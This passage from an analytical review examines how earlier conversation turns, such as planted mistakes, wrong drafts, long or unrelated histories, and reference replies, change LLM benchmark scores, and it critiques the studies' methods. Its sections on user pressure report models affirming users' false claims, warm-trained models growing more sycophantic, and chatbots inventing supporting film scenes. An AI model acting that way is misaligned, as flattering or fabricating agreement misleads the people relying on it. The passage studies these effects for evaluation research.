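With the always-correct history, the first three models get the same score and the fourth ranks last. In their own conversations, the fourth model does better than the second and third. A reference history, such as the approved answers in MT-Bench-101, can produce a wrong ranking like this when later replies build on earlier ones.

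The averages also make self-conditioning look milder than it may feel to a user. In the second row, accuracy drops by 35 points after a mistake, but long-run accuracy is only 2.7 points below 95% because mistakes are rare. Mistakes come in runs that average 1/b turns, which is 1.2 turns in the first row and 2.5 in the third.

Sinha and colleagues varied the error rate over the whole history, whereas in this model accuracy depends only on the previous turn. The long-run figures stay the same if accuracy instead falls in proportion to the share of wrong turns so far, where a is the accuracy after a history with no errors and b is the accuracy after one that is entirely wrong. A benchmark that planted an error before every request would measure only b and greatly exaggerate the harm. Readers who have both a and b can estimate how accurate the assistant would be without planted errors.

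### A wrong draft next to the question

The totals in that experiment came with no supporting argument. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested a more persuasive kind of mistake, a complete but wrong draft solution to the same problem the model had to solve. They ran 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. They instructed the model to check each draft step by step, label it correct or incorrect, and then give its own solution.

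The drafts were actual wrong answers from the three open models that did best on each task. Cheng and colleagues used only problems that these three sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the problems were fairly hard and the errors presumably not obvious. Each model answered every problem 16 times. The table gives accuracy in percent on 132 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 653 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-OSS and Nemotron are open models from OpenAI and Nvidia.

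| Model | Science, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2 | 35.7 | 31.9 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 49.4 | 37.2 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |

Cheng and colleagues summarise the drop as 10% to 20%, but on the Game of 24 one wrong draft lowered the scores of the eight open models by about 30 points on average. The strongest commercial models lost much less, but they were tested only on competition mathematics. GPT-5 fell from 91.1 to 84.8 on 21 problems from one contest. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4 with or without the draft, though a score that close to 100 leaves little room to see an effect.

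Some of the drop comes from the instructions that accompany the wrong draft. The prompt without a draft is a single line, while the prompt with one is a page of instructions about checking. When Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to check the draft, GPT-OSS-20B's score on the same contest rose from 20.5 to 42.3, compared with 58.6 for no draft. More than half of its loss there therefore depended on that instruction. But the same change lowered Nemotron-32B's score on the science questions from 49.4 to 39.4. The natural control is a correct or irrelevant draft in the same prompt. Correct drafts generally raised scores a good deal, but they also contain the answer, so they can't isolate the effect of the long prompt.

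Results from the Game of 24 offer some evidence about how a wrong draft makes later answers worse. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the similarity of two solutions measured by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, even when the prompt no longer included an invitation to reuse good ideas.

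### Knowing that the draft is wrong

Failure to notice the errors does not seem to fully explain the lower scores, because warning the models did not reliably restore them. Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to say repeatedly that the draft's answer was incorrect and must not be copied. With this warning, Nemotron-32B scored 64.9 on the science questions, close to its 66.8 with no draft. Qwen3-8B still fell from 76.3 to 48.9 on the Game of 24. The warning lowered GPT-OSS-120B's scores further on all four mathematics contests. On one of them, it scored 66.2 with no draft, 43.8 with a wrong draft and no warning, and 25.0 with a wrong draft and the warning.

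On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, five of six models did better when shown a wrong draft answer labeled as wrong than when shown no draft. Cheng and colleagues point out that this test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler reason for the improvement may be that the label rules out one of the options.

They then looked only at replies in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with no draft on three of the four contests, scoring 33.9 instead of 57.2 on one of them, and on the science questions, where it scored 25.0 instead of 44.8. Across six models and eight tasks, accuracy was lower than without a draft in 27 of the 48 combinations and higher in the other 21. Nemotron-7B improved on seven of the eight tasks. Selecting these replies favors high scores, because a model that spots the error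 probably understands the problem, so the remaining losses are stronger evidence than the gains. Recognizing a mistake therefore seems to protect some models and not others.

These results differ from those of the running-total experiment, where thinking removed the effect of earlier errors, even though both experiments included Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. The most likely explanation is that the tasks give the models different reasons to use the old material. A wrong total from forty turns ago has no bearing on the next addition, so a thinking model can ignore it. In the second experiment, the prompt requires the model to work through a plausible wrong argument before it starts its own. Follow-up questions in real conversations are often closer to the second case, as when a user asks the assistant to fix its own program.

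The experiment still differs from a conversation because the draft is part of the user's only message, with no indication of who wrote it. It therefore shows how models handle wrong material in their input, but not whether they treat an earlier assistant reply differently from text that a user pastes in.

### The same mistake from the user or the assistant

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) directly compared mistakes made by the user with mistakes made by the assistant. In the user condition, the request ends with a remark such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In the assistant condition, the user asks the question, the assistant gives the wrong answer, and the user asks the same question again without correcting it. There are up to ten such rounds before the scored reply.

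Three commercial models answered 43 problems about shapes, 50 times each. The planted answer was usually the model's own most common mistake.

| Model | No mistake | Two assistant mistakes | One user mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

Nam and colleagues report average relative drops in score of 37% (about 20 points) after the assistant's mistakes and 39% (about 22 points) after the user's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, however, fell three times as much after the user's mistake as after the assistant's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell a lot in both conditions, even though the model could reason before answering.

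Three small open models also took six multiple-choice tests of logical and social reasoning, with wrong options chosen at random as the planted answers. Their average accuracy was as follows:

| Model | No mistake | One assistant mistake | Five assistant mistakes | One user mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 49.3 | 50.0 |

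One mistake by the user lowered all three models' scores more than one by the assistant, though not on every test. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 40.9 to 22.2 after one assistant mistake but only to 36.4 after one user mistake.

The comparison also varies both who gave the wrong answer and where it appears. The user's wrong answer is in the message the model must respond to, while the assistant's is at least one message earlier. A fairer test would put the user's suggestion in an earlier turn too, followed by the same final question. The repeated rounds are also unrealistic, since few people ask an identical question six times. Someone who did would probably be unhappy with the answer, which gives the model a reason to change it, but more repetitions made the models more likely to give the same answer again.

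The wrong answers show this copying. On GPQA-Diamond, Nam and colleagues planted one of each question's three wrong options at random and counted how often a model's wrong choice matched it. A model unaffected by the planted option would match it in a third of its errors. After ten assistant mistakes, the share was between 75% and 99% for all seven open models tested. The paper's general claim that over 75% of wrong choices repeat the planted mistake is true only at that extreme. After two assistant mistakes, the share ranged from 45% to 87%. After one user mistake, it ranged from 35%, about chance level, to 89%.

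Nam and colleagues also report that planted answers made the models more confident. They measured this by asking each question 50 times and calculating the entropy of the choices, which is 0 bits if the model always picks the same option and 2 bits if it spreads its choices evenly over four options. Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.58 bits with no planted answer to 0.09 after two assistant mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B changed less, from 1.16 to 1.00, and Gemma-2-2B did not become more consistent after a user mistake. Consistency is only one sense of confidence, because a model can give the same answer every time and still describe it as uncertain. If a benchmark runs an item several times and gets the same answer each time, that is weak evidence that the model would have chosen it without the history.

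On 56 controversial claims, which had no correct answer to copy, the commercial models departed from their usual position less than 5% of the time when asked in a new conversation. This rose to 28% after two assistant replies had taken the opposite side, and to 18% when the user took the opposite side. Earlier replies attributed to a model can therefore influence its answer at least as much as the user's stated view.

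Reinforcement learning on questions with planted mistakes made the small models much more accurate on tests with similar mistakes, but the gains did not reliably carry over to repeated attempts in which the models made their own mistakes. A model tends to make mistakes on questions it finds hard, where ignoring the old answer is not enough to find the right one. A good score on planted mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a model will recover from its own.

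### When the user insists

A user can also repeat a false claim or argue for it. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) is a news release about a *Scientific Reports* study of seven older models. In conversations with repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Four of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when they got a second chance.

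Two of the findings reflect the scoring as much as the models. DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its replies. Some models also switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers call reverberation. Such a model can look either firm or gullible depending on which turn the benchmark scores.

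Pressure can also improve answers, so a test should count changes in both directions. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, researchers challenged the models' answers to 237 exam questions over three rounds. Gemini 2.0 Pro gave up 43 correct answers and corrected 10 wrong ones, while GPT-4o gave up 41 and corrected 18. Working back from the final scores, Gemini began with about 205 correct answers and GPT-4o with about 166, so Gemini gave up a smaller share of its correct answers (21%) than GPT-4o did (25%).

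How far a model gives in also depends on its training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, compared models before and after training them to sound warmer. On plain questions, the warm versions' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher. When the user added a wrong belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the gap was 11 points. Most of that gap was present without the wrong belief, so a benchmark that included only questions with wrong beliefs would overstate how much of it came from agreeing with the user.

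A false claim can also prompt the assistant to invent support for it. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes chatbots that users nudged with false claims about films. Some made up scenes that referred to Hitler and filled them with accurate historical details. In a longer conversation, such inventions could build on one another.

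In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried to study this kind of accumulation over 12 turns. They wrote nine artificial user personas and ran each under three policies: reminding the assistant at intervals to stick to what it had grounds for, giving it a safety-minded role once, or doing neither. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 then scored how strongly the assistant had confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic reminders lowered the score by 0.55 points (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73), but did no better than the one-time role instruction (a difference of 0.03 points).

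These 27 conversations give only nine matched comparisons. The reported p-value is 0.0078 because only four of the 512 possible ways to flip the signs of the nine differences give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. That is reasonable evidence of a difference for these personas, but nine invented users can't represent real ones. The judges may also have recognised the policies. Liu, Zheng and colleagues removed the instructions before scoring, but a classifier still identified the policy from the assistant's text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

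The pilot also doesn't show whether accumulation matters. All three policies include the full 12 turns, so the differences between them measure how well the instructions work. Measuring the harm done by the false premises would require asking the final question again after an equally long history in which the user's premises were true.

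## Earlier turns that are long, unrelated or helpful

Even when earlier turns contain no mistakes, each one gives the model more text to read. A turn may also be unrelated to the current question, or contain information that helps answer it. A score that falls as conversations get longer could reflect any mixture of these effects.

The way to separate them is to keep the last question the same and vary only what comes before it. Suppose a tester writes three histories of equal length: blank filler, a conversation on another subject, and a conversation with correct, relevant information. Then

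Q(useful) − Q(none) = [Q(filler) − Q(none)] + [Q(unrelated) − Q(filler)] + [Q(useful) − Q(unrelated)]

The bracketed terms are, in order, the effect of length, the effect of distraction and the value of the information. These effects can cancel out, so a history that makes no difference overall may still do a lot of good and a lot of harm. No study described here tests all four conditions on the same questions, but several measure part of the sum.

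### Length on its own

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of length. They put the facts of a short problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could evidently still retrieve the facts, since it recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems correctly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

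Essays can distract a model as well as lengthen its input, so the researchers also tried blank spaces. In a further test, they hid the filler from the model so that only the distance between the facts and the question increased, and accuracy still fell. The effect of 30,000 spaces varied among commercial models. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Claude 3.5 lost 6.0, while Gemini gained 6.2. On a four-option knowledge test, GPT-4o lost only 1.0 point, but Claude 3.5 fell from 82.2 to 14.6. Guessing would score 25, so Claude must often have failed to give a usable answer.

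Length alone can therefore hurt performance, at least over thousands of tokens. Benchmark conversations are usually much shorter, and *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* found no measurable difference when the placeholders in its replays were padded to the length of the original replies.

### Long answers to factual questions

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, each asked both alone and at the end of a conversation. The conversations contain two to five questions, and each model writes its own replies. In one, the user asks how vehicle taxation in the United Kingdom has evolved, then what the current policies are, and finally which two additional documents a driver needs to tax a vehicle in Northern Ireland. The last question makes sense on its own and is worded the same in both settings.

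Scoring starts from a list of facts that a good answer must include. One language model splits the reply into single statements, and another decides whether the reference answer supports each statement, contradicts it or does neither. Precision is the share of statements that the reference supports, and recall is the share of required facts that the reply covers. The main score, factual F1, combines precision and recall for each question and is then averaged across questions. The table shows percentages for five of the 13 models, first with the question alone and then with the model's own history.

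| Model | Factual F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0 → 28.1 | 32.2 → 29.2 | 41.9 → 42.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2 → 27.9 | 24.3 → 24.1 | 57.4 → 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 → 19.5 | 21.0 → 15.8 | 49.0 → 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.3 → 20.3 | 22.9 → 17.8 | 43.5 → 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 → 18.7 | 20.6 → 19.1 | 33.3 → 35.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that conversation weakens factual ability, but their figures suggest a milder effect. Factual F1 fell for 12 of the 13 models and precision fell for all of them, but recall rose for eight, so most models covered slightly more of the required facts while adding more other material. DeepSeek-V3's precision dropped by 5.2 points, yet the share of its statements that contradicted the reference rose only from 3.9% to 4.0%. Nearly all the drop came from additional statements that the reference neither supports nor contradicts.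 Some of these may be false, but many are presumably true remarks about vehicle tax that are missing from the reference answer, which make the reply less useful but not less accurate.

To test whether length was responsible, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the last question again with the history cut to various token budgets. Longer histories made the replies use more words per correct fact, but factual F1 fell only slightly and contradictions showed no clear trend. This is decent evidence against length as the main cause, although cutting a history also removes some of its content. Replies were also limited to 1,024 tokens, so even the longest histories contain only about 4,000 tokens of assistant text, well below the lengths at which Du and colleagues did most of their testing.

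In an appendix, they pasted the earlier questions and replies into a single message with the last question. The factual score was higher than for the last question alone, but contradictions were also more common. The single message contained essentially the same text as the chat, so the chat format itself must have had an effect.

### When a clean history beats none

For 100 finance questions, Chen and colleagues then replaced Qwen2.5-7B's earlier replies with answers they had written by hand and checked against sources. With this reference history, the model's answers were more factual and had fewer contradictions and fewer wasted words than with its own history or no history.

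The checked replies could have helped in at least two ways. A correct account of current vehicle taxation may contain part of the answer about Northern Ireland. It also shows the model a short, factual style, which could help in the way worked examples helped models in MT-Eval. Testing the model with checked replies in the same style but on an unrelated subject would separate these two effects.

Condensing the history had a similar effect without any outside facts. Qwen2.5-32B scored 22.9 on the question alone and 22.1 with its full history, but 24.1 when it first selected the relevant parts of that history. Its contradiction score was slightly worse than with no history, 3.2 compared with 2.8. Retrieving documents made a far larger difference. For Qwen2.5-7B in conversation, retrieval before the last answer raised the score from 17.7 to 40.2, and retrieval before every answer raised it to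 41.0. The model scored 40.8 on a single question with retrieval, so the advantage of the conversation, which Chen and colleagues describe as a reversal of the usual loss, is only 0.2 points.

For the opposite test, Chen and colleagues chose 85 questions on which GPT-4o had scored at least 60% with no contradictions when each was asked on its own. They varied only the preceding exchange, which was correct but unrelated, wrong and unrelated, or wrong and related. Factual scores fell and contradictions rose in that order, and related errors had by far the largest effect. This agrees with the results on planted reasoning errors discussed earlier. The drop from the original score to the score after a correct but unrelated exchange is harder to interpret. Some of the high scores used to select the questions must have been lucky, so almost any change to the prompt would have lowered the average.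 The comparison among the three histories doesn't have this problem.

### Switching to another task

People often use one chat for several unrelated jobs. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave four models six completed examples of one task, then asked them to do a different one. The earlier replies were reference answers, so the history contained no mistakes. These models are long out of date, but the pattern is still useful. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on abstract algebra, relative to no history.

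| Earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More algebra | +16.2 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +32.9 |
| News summaries | −10.4 | −7.6 | −19.3 | −22.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | +1.8 | −9.2 | −13.1 | +12.2 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 | −7.6 | −12.3 | −8.5 |

Most task switches lowered performance, but Mistral 7B did better at algebra after classifying film reviews. GPT-3.5's two losses are too uncertain to interpret because their margins of error exceed 11 points. Switching made little difference when the final task was classifying film reviews, with every change within 3% except Llama 2's 5.3% loss after algebra.

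Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a history disturbs a model, without needing to know the right answer. If r* is the reply that the model gives to request u with no history, and h is the history, the measure is

τ = average of [log P(r* | u) − log P(r* | u, h)]

A positive τ means that the history makes the original reply less likely, which may or may not be harmful. A history of film reviews gave Mistral a τ of 0.83 but improved its algebra, presumably because some of the replies that became less likely were wrong. The loss in accuracy showed no link to the length of the earlier replies, and only a weak one to how different the two tasks were.

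### The 73% drop

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure. The study tested six models on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond after histories of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Some histories were real chats on any subject. Others were series of multiple-choice questions with answers, either on science or on subjects such as law and history. In these series, the instructions on how to answer appeared either only at the top or both there and just before the last question. The table gives accuracy in percent at 64,000 tokens.

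| Model | No history | Real chats | Science, instructions at top | Science, repeated | Other subjects, instructions at top | Other subjects, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5 | 35.2 | 34.7 | 35.9 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 37.5 | 19.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 47.5 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 55.2 | 46.0 | 53.4 |
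| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 48.3 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 39.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 | 20.5 | 41.6 |

The 73% is Gemini Flash's relative drop from 47.6 to 12.8, in the condition with the longest history, unrelated subjects and instructions only at the top. It is a poor measure of the model's knowledge of science, because a model that guessed every time but answered in the right form would score about 25 on these four-option questions. If Gemini Flash was only as accurate as guessing on the replies that the scorer could read, about half were readable. If it kept its usual accuracy on them, 27% were readable (12.8 / 47.6). Hankache and colleagues read the replies and found that formatting was the main problem. Repeating the instructions brought the score back to 43.8, which recovers 89% of the loss.

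The figure therefore mostly measures how well a model follows a formatting rule given 64,000 tokens earlier. Failing to follow such a rule is a real weakness in an assistant, since developers usually put their instructions at the top. But reading the figure as a 73% loss of reasoning ability would be badly misleading.

The real chats are a better test of irrelevant text because the instructions always came right before the question. The average drop in the two longest conditions ranged from 3.5% to 13%, depending on the model. Most of the drop appeared early. GPT-4o's score fell from 52.4 with no history to 45.3 after 4,000 tokens of chat, then stayed level, at 45.8 after 64,000. For this model, the presence of other conversation seems to have mattered more than the amount.

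Newer models have not shown a drop this large from unrelated text, but the closest tests use different conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.2% of its factual score in KnowMT-Bench, where the histories are short and related to the question. Several 2026 models lose much more in ReTurn, where the earlier turns compete directly with the right answer. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can keep a format through 64,000 tokens of other material, so it is unknown whether current models would still fail at that.

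### A history that is both needed and distracting

In KnowMT-Bench, the task-switch study and the real-chat condition, a model could have ignored the history and lost only some helpful facts or examples. Real follow-ups often require one part of a conversation while another part points to the wrong answer. In ReTurn, Sun and colleagues' benchmark of video and sound clips, the model must either use the old question and ignore its old answer, or use the old clip and ignore the new one.

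The table shows some results for open-ended questions in the longer conversations, which have five user messages with clips. A "strong competitor" is a new clip that supports a plausible wrong answer. Qwen3.7-Plus received only visual tasks, and StepAudio 3 received only audio tasks.

| Model | Old question, both clips agree | Old question, clips disagree | Old clip, weak competitor | Old clip, strong competitor |
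|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 91.3 | 73.1 | 93.8 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 89.4 | 64.1 | 92.7 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 84.8 | 72.5 | 74.7 | 19.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 40.0 | 35.8 | 78.9 | 15.5 |
| StepAudio 3 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 91.0 | 51.9 |

All five models scored above 90% when they received the question and the right clip directly, but their weak points differed. StepAudio 3 had no trouble applying an old question to a new recording but often answered about the wrong recording when asked to return to an earlier one. MiniCPM-o 4.5 did badly on the old question even when both clips supported the same answer, so conflict between the clips can't be its main difficulty.

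Forgetting explains some of this, though not for every model. When Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni to repeat the earlier question, it did so correctly 96.8% of the time, but it correctly answered only 81.8% of the corresponding tasks with disagreeing clips. Restating the question in the last message raised accuracy on those tasks to 95.2%. Replacing the outdated answer with neutral text did not reliably improve accuracy, and lowered it for two of three models. Having to use a question from an earlier turn was therefore more of a problem than the old answer.

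In the multiple-choice version, the model must also remember the four options and their letters. On a sample of 128 tasks whose clips disagreed, Qwen3-Omni scored 57.8% with no reminder, 72.7% with the question repeated and 99.2% with only the options repeated. This resembles Gemini Flash's trouble with instructions at the top. What looks like a large loss in reasoning on a benchmark can be largely the model losing track of the options. Repeating the options also narrows the answer to four candidates, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

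Accuracy can also hide the effect of a competing clip. Sun and colleagues kept the question about the old clip but swapped the new clip for another. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy barely changed, from 52.6% to 51.7%, but the share of its answers that matched the replacement clip rose from 0.1% to 36.5%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but many of them now matched the clip it had been shown last.

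### Asking for improvements

Users also extend conversations by asking for a better version of the last answer. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models revise ideas, code and mathematical solutions eleven times, with 50 problems of each kind. Some requests were vague, such as "improve it", and others named a goal. At each step, the model saw only its previous answer and the new instruction, not the original problem, so the setup was closer to handing a document from one editor to the next than to continuing a chat.

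Ideas changed most in the first few rounds. Requests for novelty raised originality early but made the ideas less feasible over time. Requests for practicality worked better, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored close to the maximum for clarity and feasibility by the eighth answer. Llama 3.1 8B kept writing more without adding much. Under the novelty request, its last answer was over 16 times as long as its first, and fewer than 9% of its two- and three-word phrases were new.

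Code got worse almost immediately. Claude Sonnet 4 began with a pass rate of 90% when asked for faster programs, and the strongest models' pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth answer. Unit tests decided what passed, so a lenient judge can't explain the result. The removal of the problem statement could explain it, because a model that no longer has the statement may well change something the tests require. A user in an ordinary chat would not have removed it.

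In mathematics, by contrast, scores appeared to rise. Averaged over all the requests, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 32.4% to 45.2% and Llama 3.1 8B from 6.9% to 40.5%. Scores were highest with requests to elaborate on each step, ending at 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama, whereas they often stayed below 20% with requests for an alternative method.

The Llama result is hard to believe. These were olympiad-level problems, and a small model that could solve hardly any of them supposedly overtook Claude without seeing the problems again. Under the same request, only 1% of the phrases in its last answers were new, which suggests little new reasoning. A Gemini model that had the correct solution graded all twelve answers together, and it may have graded more leniently as the explanations got longer. Javaji and colleagues could test this by extracting the final answers and comparing them automatically.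 Without that test, the gains from elaboration are much less certain than the losses in code.

### What changes along with length

Several kinds of history helped. Long factual answers improved when the history contained checked replies to a related question or a selection of the model's own replies. In 2024, solved algebra problems helped two of the four models with problems of the same type. A few rounds with a clear goal improved ideas, but repeated revision didn't improve code once the problem statement was gone. On ReTurn's clips, a mild history sometimes did no harm, but it seldom led to better results than asking the question directly.

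In tasks where the user keeps changing a quantity, a short, correct record helped most. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran conversations with 100 user messages on topics such as warehouse stock, adjusting the difficulty to each model and then holding it constant. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty exchanges. When a program replaced the history with an exact statement of the current stock, accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher.

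This result may have little to do with the length of the history. If each answer builds on the last, errors accumulate even when every update is equally easy. A model that made a new mistake on one update in ten and never corrected any would be right only 0.9^20, or 12%, of the time after twenty updates. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem in their running-total experiment by scoring each change separately, whereas here every answer must match the true total. The summary removes the accumulated errors along with the text, so Şenol presents it as a remedy and draws no conclusion about the mechanism.

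Several of the other comparisons have a similar problem:

| Comparison | What changes besides the amount of text |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: histories cut to different lengths | Which earlier facts and errors the model can still see |
| Hankache and colleagues: longer histories with instructions at the top | The distance between the instructions and the question |
| Sun and colleagues: two or five messages with clips | The questions themselves and the number of competing clips |
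| Javaji and colleagues: first answer or twelfth | Whether the model can see the original problem |
| Şenol: full history or exact summary | Whether the recorded stock is correct and how much the model must work out |

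## Earlier replies written by someone other than the model under test

Some benchmarks, such as MultiChallenge, give every model the same conversation history, including assistant replies the model didn't write. This makes scores easy to compare, but a model may have to continue a conversation it would never have had. For example, a model that always asks which pastries the user means may have to continue from a reply that lists four invented pastries. In MT-Bench, each model writes its own earlier replies, which avoids this problem, but the prewritten user messages may then no longer fit those replies.

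Having a person read each reply before writing the next message avoids both problems, but it is slow and expensive, and the person will ask each model different things. Simulated users are a cheaper substitute.

### Three ways to run the same conversation

*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) described this dilemma before chat assistants were in wide use. The paper uses QuAC, a collection of conversations between pairs of crowd workers. One worker asks about a topic, and the other answers with extracts from a passage that the first cannot see.

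P is the passage, H is the questioner and M is the model. Qi and Ai are the question and answer in round i, and a star marks text from the original dataset. The symbol ~ means that the person or model on its right produced the text on its left after seeing everything in the brackets.

| Evaluation | Next question | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Live conversation with a person | Qi ~ H(Q1, A1, …, Qi−1, Ai−1) | Ai ~ M(P, Q1, A1, …, Qi−1, Ai−1, Qi) |
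| Reference history | Qi*, from the dataset | Ai ~ M(P, Q1\*, A1\*, …, Qi−1\*, Ai−1\*, Qi\*) |
| Own history, old questions | Qi*, from the dataset | Ai ~ M(P, Q1\*, A1, …, Qi−1\*, Ai−1, Qi\*) |

The question depends on the model's answers only in the first row. In the third row, the model sees its own answers, but the questioner wrote Qi* after reading the dataset's answers rather than the model's.

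To find out how much this matters, Li and colleagues had crowd workers talk to four question-answering systems about 100 of the passages. All four systems build on BERT, a language model from 2018, and either pick out a piece of the passage as the answer or reply that they cannot answer. The workers asked 8 to 12 questions per conversation without seeing the passage, then read it and marked the answers. They often marked "cannot answer" as wrong without checking, and accepted any date in reply to a "when" question, so two more people checked every answer. The study collected 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions.

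| System | Reference history | Own history | Own history, repaired questions | Live with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 82.6 |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 81.0 |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 87.8 |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 87.9 |

The first three columns give F1, which here measures word overlap with the approved answer, and the last gives the percentage of answers that people judged correct. The two kinds of score can't be compared directly, because people accept good answers that the dataset lacks, but the order of the models can. GraphFlow beats plain BERT with the reference history but loses to it in live conversation. ExCorD's 2.3-point lead over HAM with the reference history shrinks to almost nothing in live conversation.

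### Why BERT and GraphFlow changed places

Li and colleagues' other figures suggest that the reversal depended more on the questions people asked than on the answers in the history, though the researchers take it as evidence against reference histories.

Some questions have no answer in the passage, and the right reply is then "cannot answer". People asked BERT far more of these (34.6% of its questions) than they asked GraphFlow (20.6%). BERT handled 95.2% of them correctly but only 75.9% of the answerable ones, while GraphFlow managed 72.5% and 83.2%. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, overall accuracy is

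BERT: 75.9(1 − u) + 95.2u

GraphFlow: 83.2(1 − u) + 72.5u

The two scores are equal when u is about 24%. In the original dataset u is 20.2%, and at that share GraphFlow would have led 81.0 to 79.8, as it did with the reference history. This assumes that each system's accuracy on each kind of question stays the same when the mix changes, which is probably only roughly true. The actual gap of 1.6 points is also less than two standard errors, even treating every question as independent.

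The difference in questions is still a real effect of talking to a system, and a fixed set of questions cannot reproduce it. Li and colleagues explain that GraphFlow rarely says it cannot answer, and any answer, right or wrong, gives the questioner something to follow up.

The own-history test ranks BERT above GraphFlow, as the human evaluation does, but for a different reason. With its own answers in the history, GraphFlow recognised only 33.0% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 59.3% after reference answers and 72.5% in conversation with people. On answerable questions alone, GraphFlow stayed slightly ahead of BERT. The agreement with the human ranking is therefore partly luck and a weak reason to prefer own histories.

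### Questions that no longer make sense

ExCorD, the best of the four systems, lost 6.5 points when its own answers replaced the reference answers, and GraphFlow lost 15.3. Two causes could lie behind these drops. The systems' mistakes may have misled them later, or the old questions may have stopped fitting the conversation. Li and colleagues read 100 of ExCorD's conversations to look for the second cause and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid. They sorted these into three groups:

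- Unresolved references (44.0%). Asked for a band's first song, the model says that it cannot answer. The next question is "How did it fare?"
- Incoherence (39.1%). The dataset's answer mentions that Billy Graham caught mumps, but the model's answer mentions only a period of recuperation. The next question asks about his mumps diagnosis.
- A changed correct answer (16.9%). Asked for other interesting facts about a band, the model reports that one bassist left instead of that another returned. The next question asks what happened after "this change in crew", which now refers to a different event.

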